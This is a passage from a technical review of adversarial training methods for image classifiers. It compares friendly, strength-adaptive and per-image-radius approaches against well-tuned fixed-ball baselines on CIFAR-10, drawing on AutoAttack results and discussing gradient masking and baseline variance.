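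Supporters of smaller radii reply that a large perturbation can stop the network from fitting a hard image or distort the boundary around it. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with two separable classes with a margin of 1.75, where training at radius 1 produces a good boundary but training at radius 4 produces a poor one. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves a related result in a simplified model, where adding hard examples to adversarial training raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

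Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct experimental support. They divided each batch into 32 groups by confidence and halved the radius of the least confident group, which contains four images. Clean accuracy rose by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD by 0.47 and accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack by 0.41. This result is compatible with the MART experiment, because the smaller radius applied to 3% of the images instead of 13% and still allowed perturbations of 4/255. It seems safe to reduce the radius moderately for a few images, at least in fast training, but not to remove the attack from many.

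A minimum radius limits the damage if a rule sets an image's radius too small. MWPB, DDG and the ImageNet version of IAAT all have a minimum. SDWPB never reduces the radius below 8, yet it matches MWPB under AutoAttack, so the robustness gains of both rules probably come from larger radii on easy images.

Low confidence can mean that an image is ambiguous or that the network has not yet learned it, and none of these rules can distinguish the two cases. Balaji and colleagues thought the images to which IAAT gave small radii often looked ambiguous, but their paper shows only a selection of them. None of the five papers reports robust accuracy separately for images with small radii, which would test whether the network had failed to learn them.

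## Limiting the attack's loss instead of its size

IAAT and CAT use the outcome of one attack to set the radius of the next. Other methods monitor the attack as it runs and stop it once it has affected the network enough. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops soon after the network misclassifies the image. Strength-adaptive adversarial training (SAAT) stops when the loss reaches a set level, and enlarges the radius for images that are harder to attack.

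### Friendly adversarial training

Early in training, PGD often pushes an image across the decision boundary within a few steps, and the remaining steps push it deeper into the wrong class. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that this can make training fail because altered images of one class end up among the ordinary images of another, which they call cross-over mixture.

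CIFAR-10 training images are too far apart for this to happen at 8/255, so Zhang and colleagues looked for it in the late-layer outputs of a small network trained on ordinary images of birds and deer. The two classes were separate for unaltered images, heavily mixed after 20 steps of PGD, and much less mixed when PGD stopped at the first misclassification. This is weak evidence, since any strong attack on an undefended network will give birds deer-like features. Their results at large radii are more persuasive. With a ResNet-18, the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training dropped sharply at training radii above about 15/255, while FAT continued to work.

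FAT looks for the mildest perturbation that still fools the network:

minimise ℓ(x′, y) over the ball, subject to ℓ(x′, y) − min over classes k of ℓ(x′, k) ≥ ρ

The constraint requires the cross-entropy loss for the correct class to exceed the loss for some wrong class by at least ρ. If the network gives "deer" 60% and the correct class, "bird", 30%, the difference is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the ball contains no point that the network misclassifies, FAT maximises the loss as usual.

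FAT runs ordinary PGD for up to ten steps, but allows only τ more steps after the first misclassification. With τ = 0, it doesn't perturb images that the network already misclassifies, and leaving such images unperturbed sharply lowered robust accuracy in the MART experiment. Zhang and colleagues start their largest networks at τ = 0 and raise it during training. Even with τ fixed, the attack takes more steps as the network becomes more robust and harder to fool.

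The justification for the method is that the clean loss plus the loss at the perturbed images is an upper bound on the robust error. The proof assumes that the loss is at least 1 at every misclassified point, so the misclassified point with the lowest loss is enough to count the error. Using that point gives a tighter bound than using the point with the highest loss, but training on a tighter bound need not produce a more robust network.

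The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a test radius of 8/255. The last column shows results under PGD on Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. The baseline figures come from earlier papers.

| Network | Training and radius | Clean | 20-step PGD | Margin-loss PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-32-10 | Fixed ball, 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| | FAT, 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| | FAT, 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
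| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES, 0.031 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| | FAT with TRADES, 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| | FAT with TRADES, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At 8/255, FAT seems to raise clean accuracy by about two points with almost no loss of robustness. Zhang and colleagues concluded that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy, but they did not test with AutoAttack.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) added FAT's stopping rule to standard adversarial training and kept all other settings the same. It tested three schedules for raising τ, and the table shows the one with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack.

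| Network | Training at 8/255 | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Full PGD | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| | Early-stopped PGD | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Full PGD | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| | Early-stopped PGD | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |

Stopping the attack early lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about two points on both networks, and most of that drop did not show up under PGD. FAT therefore trades robustness for clean accuracy, much as a smaller radius does.

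The FAT network on RobustBench, a WideResNet-34-10, does better, with 53.51% accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.52% on clean images. The original TRADES network has 53.08% and 84.92%, so its clean accuracy is slightly higher. RobustBench does not list the FAT network's training radius, but the network's clean accuracy is closest to that of the TRADES version of FAT trained at 16/255. If it is that version, it combines early stopping with a ball twice the usual radius.

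### A minimum loss for every attack

SAAT, which Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, addresses the opposite problem. As a network becomes more robust, an attack of fixed radius does less and less harm. SAAT therefore requires every attack to reach a loss of ρ:

minimise ℓ(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ℓ(x + δ, y) ≥ ρ

With cross-entropy and ρ = 1.5, the network must give the right class a probability of at most e^(−1.5), or 22%. The formula does not mention distance, so any point with a loss of exactly ρ is a solution, however far it is from the image. The algorithm keeps perturbations small by starting at a radius of zero:

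1. If the unaltered image already has a loss of at least ρ, train on it as it is.
2. Otherwise, raise the radius by 2/255 and take up to three PGD steps of 2/255.
3. Stop as soon as the loss reaches ρ. If it does not, repeat step 2 until the radius reaches a cap, ε_max.
4. Update the weights on the resulting images.

The cap is necessary because some images never reach the threshold, even at a radius of 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole picture.

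Suppose ρ = 1.5 and the loss around an image rises linearly with L-infinity distance from it. The table shows this hypothetical image at different points in training, with distances in units of 1/255.

| Stage | Clean loss | Rise per unit of distance | Final radius | Final loss | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.3 | not needed | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Early | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.7 | 4 |
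| Middle | 0.5 | 0.125 | 8 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Late | 0.3 | 0.1 | 12 | 1.5 | 16 |

The same loss threshold gives a radius of 4 early in training and 12 late. With a radius cap of 8, the late attack would stop at a loss of 1.1. The search also slows as the network improves, and an image whose loss never reaches the threshold takes 21 steps at a cap of 14.

### Loss limits and distance penalties

A fixed ball sets the distance and lets the loss vary, and a loss limit does the reverse. A penalty sets only the rate at which the attacker trades distance for loss. The next table shows all three for the earlier images with gradient norms 2 and 0.4, again assuming a linear loss. The loss-limited attacker has to raise each image's loss by 0.5.

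| Attacker | Distance, steep image | Distance, flat image | Rise in loss, steep | Rise in loss, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Penalty, γ = 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Loss limit | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A penalised attacker could make the same moves as the loss-limited one only if γ were set separately for each image, here to 4 for the steep image and 0.16 for the flat one. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for such a weight for each image. MMA's boundary search also limits the loss, with a threshold of zero on the margin loss.

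With a fixed γ, the penalised attacker weakens as training flattens the loss. The loss-limited attacker instead makes larger perturbations, until it reaches the cap. If the steep image's gradient norm falls from 2 to 1, the loss-limited attacker has to move that image by 0.5, twice as far as before.

### What the threshold controls

Yu and colleagues wanted to control what they call robustness disparity, the loss of accuracy per unit of attack radius, averaged over several radii. With the cap at 128/255, which is effectively no limit, they raised ρ from 0 to 2.2 on a PreActResNet-18. The gap between clean and robust accuracy shrank steadily and had almost closed at 2.2, above which training failed.

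One proposed explanation for the training failure is that robust accuracy must stay below clean accuracy. A simpler one is that learning from the images barely lowers the training loss. A network can ignore the image and give all ten classes equal probability, for a loss of 2.3. If the attacker can push almost every image to a loss of 2.2, doing better than that can lower the loss by only about 0.1.

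A small gap in robustness is not good in itself, since a network that ignores the image also has no robustness disparity. The same caution applies to the finding that the gap grows with network width under a fixed ball but stays steady under SAAT. A gap that grows because clean accuracy has risen does not harm the user.

With a cap of 14/255, raising the threshold ρ lowered clean accuracy throughout but improved robust accuracy only at first. Raising ρ from 1.3 to 1.7 lowered clean accuracy from 78.40% to 76.37% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.08% to 48.86%. Raising it further to 2.0 lowered both, to 74.63% and 48.36%.

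### Small losses and robust overfitting

The case for a minimum loss comes partly from an earlier study by an overlapping group, *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022). They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and left out images according to their loss under attack. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left out the small-loss images but remained when they left out the large-loss images, which Yinpeng Dong and colleagues had blamed for it. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small after the first cut in the learning rate.

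The study then kept these images but raised their loss towards a minimum of 1.5. When it did this by perturbing the network's weights, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.70% at the best point in training and 50.32% at the end, compared with 47.99% and 42.08% for standard training. Multiplying the small losses instead also removed most of the overfitting, but accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at only 28.12%, despite 56.90% under PGD. A small drop in accuracy late in training is therefore not enough to show that a method works.

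SAAT raises the loss by enlarging the image perturbation. Yu and colleagues tested its two effects separately. SAAT-down keeps the cap at 8/255, so it only weakens attacks on easily fooled images. SAAT-up strengthens attacks on resistant images by raising the cap. The table gives their results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested at 8/255. Each entry shows accuracy at the best checkpoint, then at the end of training. AWP perturbs the weights as well as the images.

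| Training | Clean, best → last | AutoAttack, best → last |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ball, 8/255 | 82.02% → 83.89% | 48.23% → 42.88% |
| SAAT-down, cap 8/255, ρ = 1.5 | 82.97% → 85.31% | 45.54% → 42.77% |
| SAAT-up, cap 10/255, ρ = 1.5 | 80.81% → 82.14% | 47.83% → 44.67% |
| SAAT-up, cap 14/255, ρ = 1.7 | 76.37% → 76.38% | 48.86% → 47.17% |
| SAAT-up, cap 20/255, ρ = 1.5 | 71.89% → 72.15% | 45.96% → 44.94% |
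| AWP, fixed ball | 81.47% → 80.20% | 49.96% → 49.28% |
| AWP with SAAT-up, cap 9/255, ρ = 1.7 | 79.49% → 77.91% | 50.67% → 49.29% |

SAAT-down repeats Pang and colleagues' result for FAT. At its best checkpoint, it matched fixed-ball training under PGD but scored 2.7 points lower under AutoAttack. Raising the cap from 8/255 to 9/255 in SAAT-up recovered 2.2 of those points, far more than any further increase added. This suggests that SAAT-up keeps the full standard attack on easy images and adds to it only on resistant ones. If so, the robustness gain comes from the larger radii, as it probably does with MWPB and SDWPB, rather than from stopping the attack early.

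SAAT-up reduces robust overfitting. With a cap of 14/255 and ρ = 1.7, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.7 points after its peak, compared with 5.4 for the fixed ball. But the peak was only 0.6 points higher than the fixed ball's, and clean accuracy at the peak was 5.7 points lower. A fixed-ball network stopped at its peak has higher AutoAttack and clean accuracy than this SAAT network trained to the end. AWP already prevents most of the overfitting, and adding SAAT-up to it gained 0.7 points at the peak and nothing at the end.

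Yu and colleagues attribute the decline at high caps to robustness shifting towards larger perturbations, which a test at 8/255 does not measure. That is plausible, but the table has no fixed-ball network trained at a larger radius. In the SR-WDRO experiments, enlarging the ball to 10/255 raised final accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. SAAT-up with the same cap raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8, so most of its benefit may come from the larger radius.

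The journal version, *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2026), keeps the loss constraint and still aims to control the accuracy gap and reduce overfitting. Its claims are stronger than those of the 2022 version. It claims "precise control" of the gap instead of flexible control, and robustness that "substantially improves" on standard adversarial training. The 2022 results support a substantial improvement only over a fixed-ball network that was left to overfit.

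## Relaxed methods against a well-tuned fixed ball

In their own papers, most of the relaxed methods beat the fixed-ball network on at least one measure. The table lists the changes on CIFAR-10 in percentage points. The test radius is 8/255 in L-infinity unless the attack column lists L2. For WRM, the soft maximum, DDN, MMA and FAT, the figures come from other researchers' comparisons, which used a closer baseline or a stronger attack than the original papers did.

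| Method | What is relaxed | What must be tuned | Training cost | Strongest attack in the comparison | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRM | a price on squared distance replaces the limit | γ | 2 × fixed ball | AutoAttack, L2 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Fixed multiplier | a price on distance replaces the limit | λ, step size | half the attack time of ten-step PGD | 40-step PGD, L2 radius 1.0 | +1.8 | +2.7 |
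| UDR | the ball's hard edge | τ, step size for λ | about 12% more | AutoAttack | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Shared budget | the limit applies to the average | p, ε | up to 20 epochs of fine-tuning | 20-step PGD | −1.2 | +2.9 |
| Soft maximum | a weighted average replaces the worst case | β | grows with the number of samples | PGD | +8.8 | −38.1 |
| ARMOR with TRADES | the attacker also reweights images | budget, divergence | up to two extra learned numbers | AutoAttack | 0.0 | +2.7 |
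| SR-WDRO | soft edge plus reweighting | reweighting budget, UDR's settings | 13% more | AutoAttack | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| MPA | a price, with shared starting points | λ, rounds, steps | 5.5 × fixed ball | AutoAttack, L2 | +1.3 | +4.2 |
| ICNN-DRO | a price, with one learned map | λ, size of the map | 6.1 × fixed ball | AutoAttack, L2 | +1.4 | +7.5 |
| DDN | images move to the boundary | cap | 30 epochs after 200 ordinary ones | PGD and transferred attacks, L2 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
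| MMA | images move to the boundary | cap, weight of clean loss | ten PGD steps plus a boundary search | AutoAttack | +0.1 | −7.4 |
| IAAT | one radius per image | radius step, smoothing, warm-up | one or two extra attacks per image | 1,000-step PGD | +4.5 | +1.7 |
| CAT | one radius and label per image | radius step, cap, label weight | a ten-step attack | PGD on the margin loss | +5.1 | +13.3 |
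| MWPB | one radius per image | α, warm-up | one extra prediction per image | AutoAttack | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling | one radius per image | three weights, radius range | a gradient and three dropout passes | AutoAttack | +1.8 | +8.3 |
| DDG | one radius and label per image | κ, penalty weight | a one-step attack | AutoAttack | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| FAT | the attack stops once it succeeds | τ | less than full PGD | AutoAttack | +2.2 | −2.0 |
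| SAAT | a loss target sets the radius | ρ, cap | up to 21 PGD steps at a cap of 14/255 | AutoAttack | −5.7 | +0.6 |

Twelve of the 18 comparisons used AutoAttack. In those, only MPA, ICNN-DRO, MWPB and Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling clearly raised both clean and robust accuracy. The size of each gain depends on how good the baseline was.

### Matching clean accuracy

Every method in the table, like fixed-ball training, has a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, so one pair of clean and robust accuracies is a single point on a curve. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) traced such a curve in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* by varying β in a version of TRADES. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a million extra images from a generative model.

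| β | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% |
| 5 | 87.19% | 61.05% |
| 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% |
| 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% |

Lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy by two points without reducing robustness. The baseline can therefore reach 88.6% clean and 60.9% robust accuracy through tuning alone, but a new method with the same scores would look like a clear advance if it were compared with the baseline at β = 6. To avoid this error, researchers can tune both methods to the same clean accuracy or plot robust against clean accuracy for each. Azizmalayeri and Rohban matched clean accuracy, and Balaji and colleagues trained fixed-ball networks at eight radii, but neither study ran AutoAttack on the fixed-ball networks.

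Some papers instead combine clean and robust accuracy into one score. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses both the plain average and the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower number. The two scores can rank the same models differently. In the *Bag of Tricks* comparison, stopping the attack early raised a WideResNet's clean accuracy from 86.07% to 88.29% and lowered its robust accuracy from 52.19% to 50.19%. The average rises from 69.1 to 69.2, while the harmonic mean falls from 65.0 to 64.0.

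### Tuning the fixed ball

Training with a larger radius is the simplest alternative to a relaxed method. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* tested training radii 1.1 and 1.2 times the standard 8/255 on a WideResNet-28-10, with and without 500,000 extra unlabelled images. The test attack used the standard radius and combined parts of AutoAttack with a strong targeted attack.

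| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ball, 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Fixed ball, 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| Fixed ball, 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

Without extra images, training with the largest radius closed 1.0 of the 1.1-point gap between plain adversarial training and TRADES, and gave higher clean accuracy than TRADES. With extra images, it closed only about a third of the gap. TRADES did not benefit in the same way from a larger radius.

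Ten runs of the baseline at 8/255 varied by about 0.23 points in robust accuracy and 1.2 points in clean accuracy. The difference in robust accuracy between two single runs would typically vary by about 0.33 points. UDR's WideResNet gains of 0.5 to 0.9 points are therefore only modest evidence of a real improvement if each comes from one run. The variation in clean accuracy may also explain why it was lower at 8.8/255 than at 9.6/255.

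Other changes to the baseline help as much as most relaxations do. In the same study, averaging the network's weights during training raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points. A WideResNet-34-20 scored 52.91%, two points above the baseline, with about five times as many weights.

On PreActResNet-18, PGD training with weight averaging also outperforms SAAT without AWP. The PGD network had 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% under AutoAttack in the results that Wang and colleagues collected, while SAAT's most robust network had 76.37% and 48.86%. A relaxed method could use weight averaging too, so the fairest test would add it to both.

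Even the plainest baseline differs a great deal between papers. Each row below reports PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Source of the baseline | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues, for UDR | 86.4% | 42.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, for SR-WDRO | 84.80% | 41.62% |
| Wang and colleagues, for *Robust Alignment* | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| Fakorede and colleagues, for MWPB | 84.10% | 47.95% |
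| Pang and colleagues, 2022 | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* | 82.52% | 48.51% |

The AutoAttack scores span almost seven points, and nearly every relaxation gained less than that. Robust overfitting probably explains the two lowest scores. SR-WDRO's final network, at 83.34% clean and 44.06% robust accuracy, beat its own baseline but scored below Fakorede and colleagues' fixed-ball network on both measures. UDR's version of PGD training reached 44.8% robust accuracy, also below the four stronger baselines, though its clean accuracy of 86.4% was higher than theirs.

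MWPB compares better with a well-tuned fixed ball. Its ResNet-18 reached 83.78% clean and 49.96% robust accuracy. On a WideResNet it gained 2.2 points, about twice what a larger fixed radius gave in the sweep above, although the sweep used a different WideResNet and no warm-up. ARMOR with TRADES also stands out, with 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 80.8% clean accuracy. The baseline for Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling was too weak for its results to stand out.

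### What PGD misses

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* describes how badly a PGD-only test can fail. It compares two TRADES networks trained on CIFAR-100 with the same settings and different random seeds:

| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

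The unstable network has higher accuracy on both clean images and images attacked with PGD, which is the pattern that papers report as an improved trade-off. Under AutoAttack, however, it is about half as robust. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did far more damage than PGD, so the network's gradients must have been a poor guide for PGD, a problem called gradient masking. In the unstable run, the loss around the images had become jagged, and PGD could no longer climb it reliably. At some points in training, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones.

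With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs showed masking at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. The study counted a run as masked when its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. Since lowering β is the usual way to gain clean accuracy with TRADES, a trade-off curve drawn with PGD could look best at the low β values where PGD is least reliable. Choosing the final network by its PGD accuracy adds to the problem, because it favours networks that PGD can't attack properly.

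The choice of loss in the training attack can cause a milder version of the same error. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss in the training attack. Accuracy rose from 53.87% to 54.72% under 40-step PGD but fell from 50.80% to 48.79% under the stronger combined attack. The fixed-multiplier method also trains with a margin loss, which is one more reason to doubt the lead over L2 training that it shows under PGD.

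### The L2 baseline in the transport-map experiments

MPA and ICNN-DRO were tested with AutoAttack and made some of the largest gains in the cross-method table, but their fixed-ball baseline is far weaker than other networks trained with ordinary L2 adversarial training. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.5. The ResNet-50 is by Logan Engstrom and colleagues, and its figures come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*.

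| Training | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ball, transport-map experiment | ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 50.26% |
| MPA | ResNet-18 | 91.39% | 54.47% |
| ICNN-DRO | ResNet-18 | 91.41% | 57.71% |
| Fixed ball, Rice and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | 88.67% | 67.68% |
| Fixed ball, Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 90.83% | 69.24% |

Engstrom's network is 11.5 points more robust than ICNN-DRO's, with nearly the same clean accuracy, but it is also larger. Network size can't explain most of the difference in robustness, because Rice's network is about the same size as ICNN-DRO's and is still 10 points more robust, though its clean accuracy is 2.7 points lower.

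The training schedules also differ. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues started adversarial training from a network already trained on ordinary images. That alone is not necessarily harmful, since DDN training did the same and reached 66.44%, though on a WideResNet.

A weak attack during fixed-ball training could also explain some of ICNN-DRO's lead, though nobody has tested this. PGD in an L2 ball usually rescales the gradient so that every step has the same length. In the transport-map experiment, the fixed-ball attacker's step length was instead the gradient norm times a multiplier of at most 0.25. If the gradient norm at a confidently classified image stays near 0.01, 20 steps move the image by at most about 0.05, a tenth of the radius. A learned map that perturbs all images together would avoid this problem.

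Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say that they were not trying to build a state-of-the-art training pipeline and that others can combine their methods with existing techniques. That is a reasonable aim for a paper about the geometry of attacks, but their gains do not show that a transport map improves on a well-tuned fixed ball. Showing that would require adding the map to a baseline that already scores about 68%.

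### RobustBench for scale

The RobustBench entries in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) run up to 2024. The leading L-infinity network on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-94-16, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The leading L2 network has 95.51% and 87.28%, respectively. Clean and AutoAttack accuracy average 87.49% and 53.44% across the 98 L-infinity networks, and 91.79% and 76.36% across the 20 L2 networks.

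UDR and MWPB both reach about 54% with a WideResNet-34-10 and TRADES, close to the L-infinity average. Most of the gap to the best results comes from larger networks and more data. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reached 57.20% on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.88% with extra images, using a WideResNet-70-16, weight averaging and a smoother activation function.

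Bunzel argues that papers should also report the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, because otherwise readers can't see how much accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. On average, clean accuracy is 7.6 points lower for the L-infinity networks than for their ordinary counterparts and 3.5 points lower for the L2 networks, although about half of the comparisons use a related architecture instead of the same one. An ordinary ResNet-18 scores 93.02%, about ten points more than the better PGD baselines above, so a relaxation that raises clean accuracy by two points recovers about a fifth of the loss.

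### Constant predictions as the cause

The case for relaxing the ball assumes that a single radius causes much of the lost accuracy. Pang and colleagues blame the training objective instead. Write p for the true probabilities of the classes at an image and q for the network's. Standard adversarial training minimises

average of [ max over x′ in the ball of KL( p at x, q at x′ ) ]

This asks the network to give the same probabilities everywhere in the ball, even where the true ones change. Suppose the true probability of "bird" is 90% at x and 60% at x′. A network that reports exactly these numbers is perfect, but the objective still charges it 0.23 for its answer at x′. The self-consistent robust error (SCORE) compares both sets of probabilities at the same point:

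average of [ max over x′ in the ball of KL( p at x′, q at x′ ) ]

The minimum is now zero, and a network that outputs the true probabilities reaches it. In a one-dimensional example with 60,000 training points, a network trained on SCORE came close to the true probabilities, but one trained on the standard objective did not.

For real images nobody knows how p changes around x, so it isn't possible to minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance between probability vectors. The triangle inequality then gives

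| standard error − C | ≤ SCORE ≤ standard error + C

where C is the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. Lowering the standard error lowers the upper bound on SCORE. Once the standard error falls below C, however, the lower bound starts to rise. In another one-dimensional example, C was about 0.12, so pushing the standard error down to 0.05 forces SCORE to be at least 0.07. Pang and colleagues suggest that this contributes to robust overfitting.

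In practice, they replace the KL divergence with squared error. The squared-error versions also clip the loss. The table gives ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| | squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| | squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |

These gains are about as large as those of the better relaxed methods, and they require no extra computation or change to the ball. With a WideResNet-28-10 and a million generated images, squared error raised clean accuracy from 85.97% to 88.10% and robust accuracy from 60.73% to 61.51%.

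The results support the new loss more than the diagnosis. With squared error, PGD training still compares the prediction at x′ with the label at x, so it still pushes the network toward constant predictions. Squared error also penalizes the network less for giving the right class a very low probability, which alone could explain the gains. Testing the diagnosis directly would require estimating how p changes around each image. Pang and colleagues tried this, but their estimates were too noisy to use.

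The two diagnoses overlap. C depends on the radius, because the true probabilities can change more within a larger ball. Giving ambiguous images a smaller radius would reduce C, so IAAT's approach could relieve the problem SCORE identifies. Pang and colleagues also accept that a trade-off remains when training data are limited.

### Recent methods that keep the ball

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, also object to constant predictions. They measured how much PGD changed the logits of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and found that successful attacks changed them less than failed ones did. They conclude that training had already made the network too insensitive around the images it failed on. A simpler reading is that the correct class led only narrowly on those images, so a small change was enough to flip the prediction. Their method, RPAT,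 adds a term that encourages the logits to change steadily along the path from the original image to the attacked one.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues compare RPAT with ReBAT, an earlier method that rebalances the network and its attacker during training. On a PreActResNet-18, RPAT reached 82.27% clean accuracy and 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT.

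Wang and colleagues' own method, RAAT, keeps the full ball for most images. It uses a small fixed perturbation for images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack of only 0.8/255. This choice follows from a preliminary experiment, in which weakening or removing the perturbation on these fragile images hardly affected robustness, but doing so on the other images reduced it sharply. RAAT also creates two randomly altered copies of each image, attacks both and blends the results. It trains the network to make its prediction for the blend match the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

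On a ResNet-18, RAAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD rose by 2.7 points, more than twice the gain under AutoAttack. On a PreActResNet-18, adding RAAT to ReBAT's code gave 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% under AutoAttack, 0.7 and 0.9 points above ReBAT alone. RAAT is partly a relaxed method, so these results do not show that an unchanged ball is enough.

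Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger gain in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*. They found that many attacked images fooled networks trained in four different ways, and argued that forcing such images into their original class is too strict. Their method, DUCAT, gives every class a dummy twin. Training steers attacked images mainly towards the twin, and at test time a prediction of the twin counts as the original class. With PGD training on a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 58.61%.

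AutoAttack only pushes an image away from its true class, so many attacked images are classified as the dummy twin and still count as correct. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attacked the true class and its twin together and lowered the defence's accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%.
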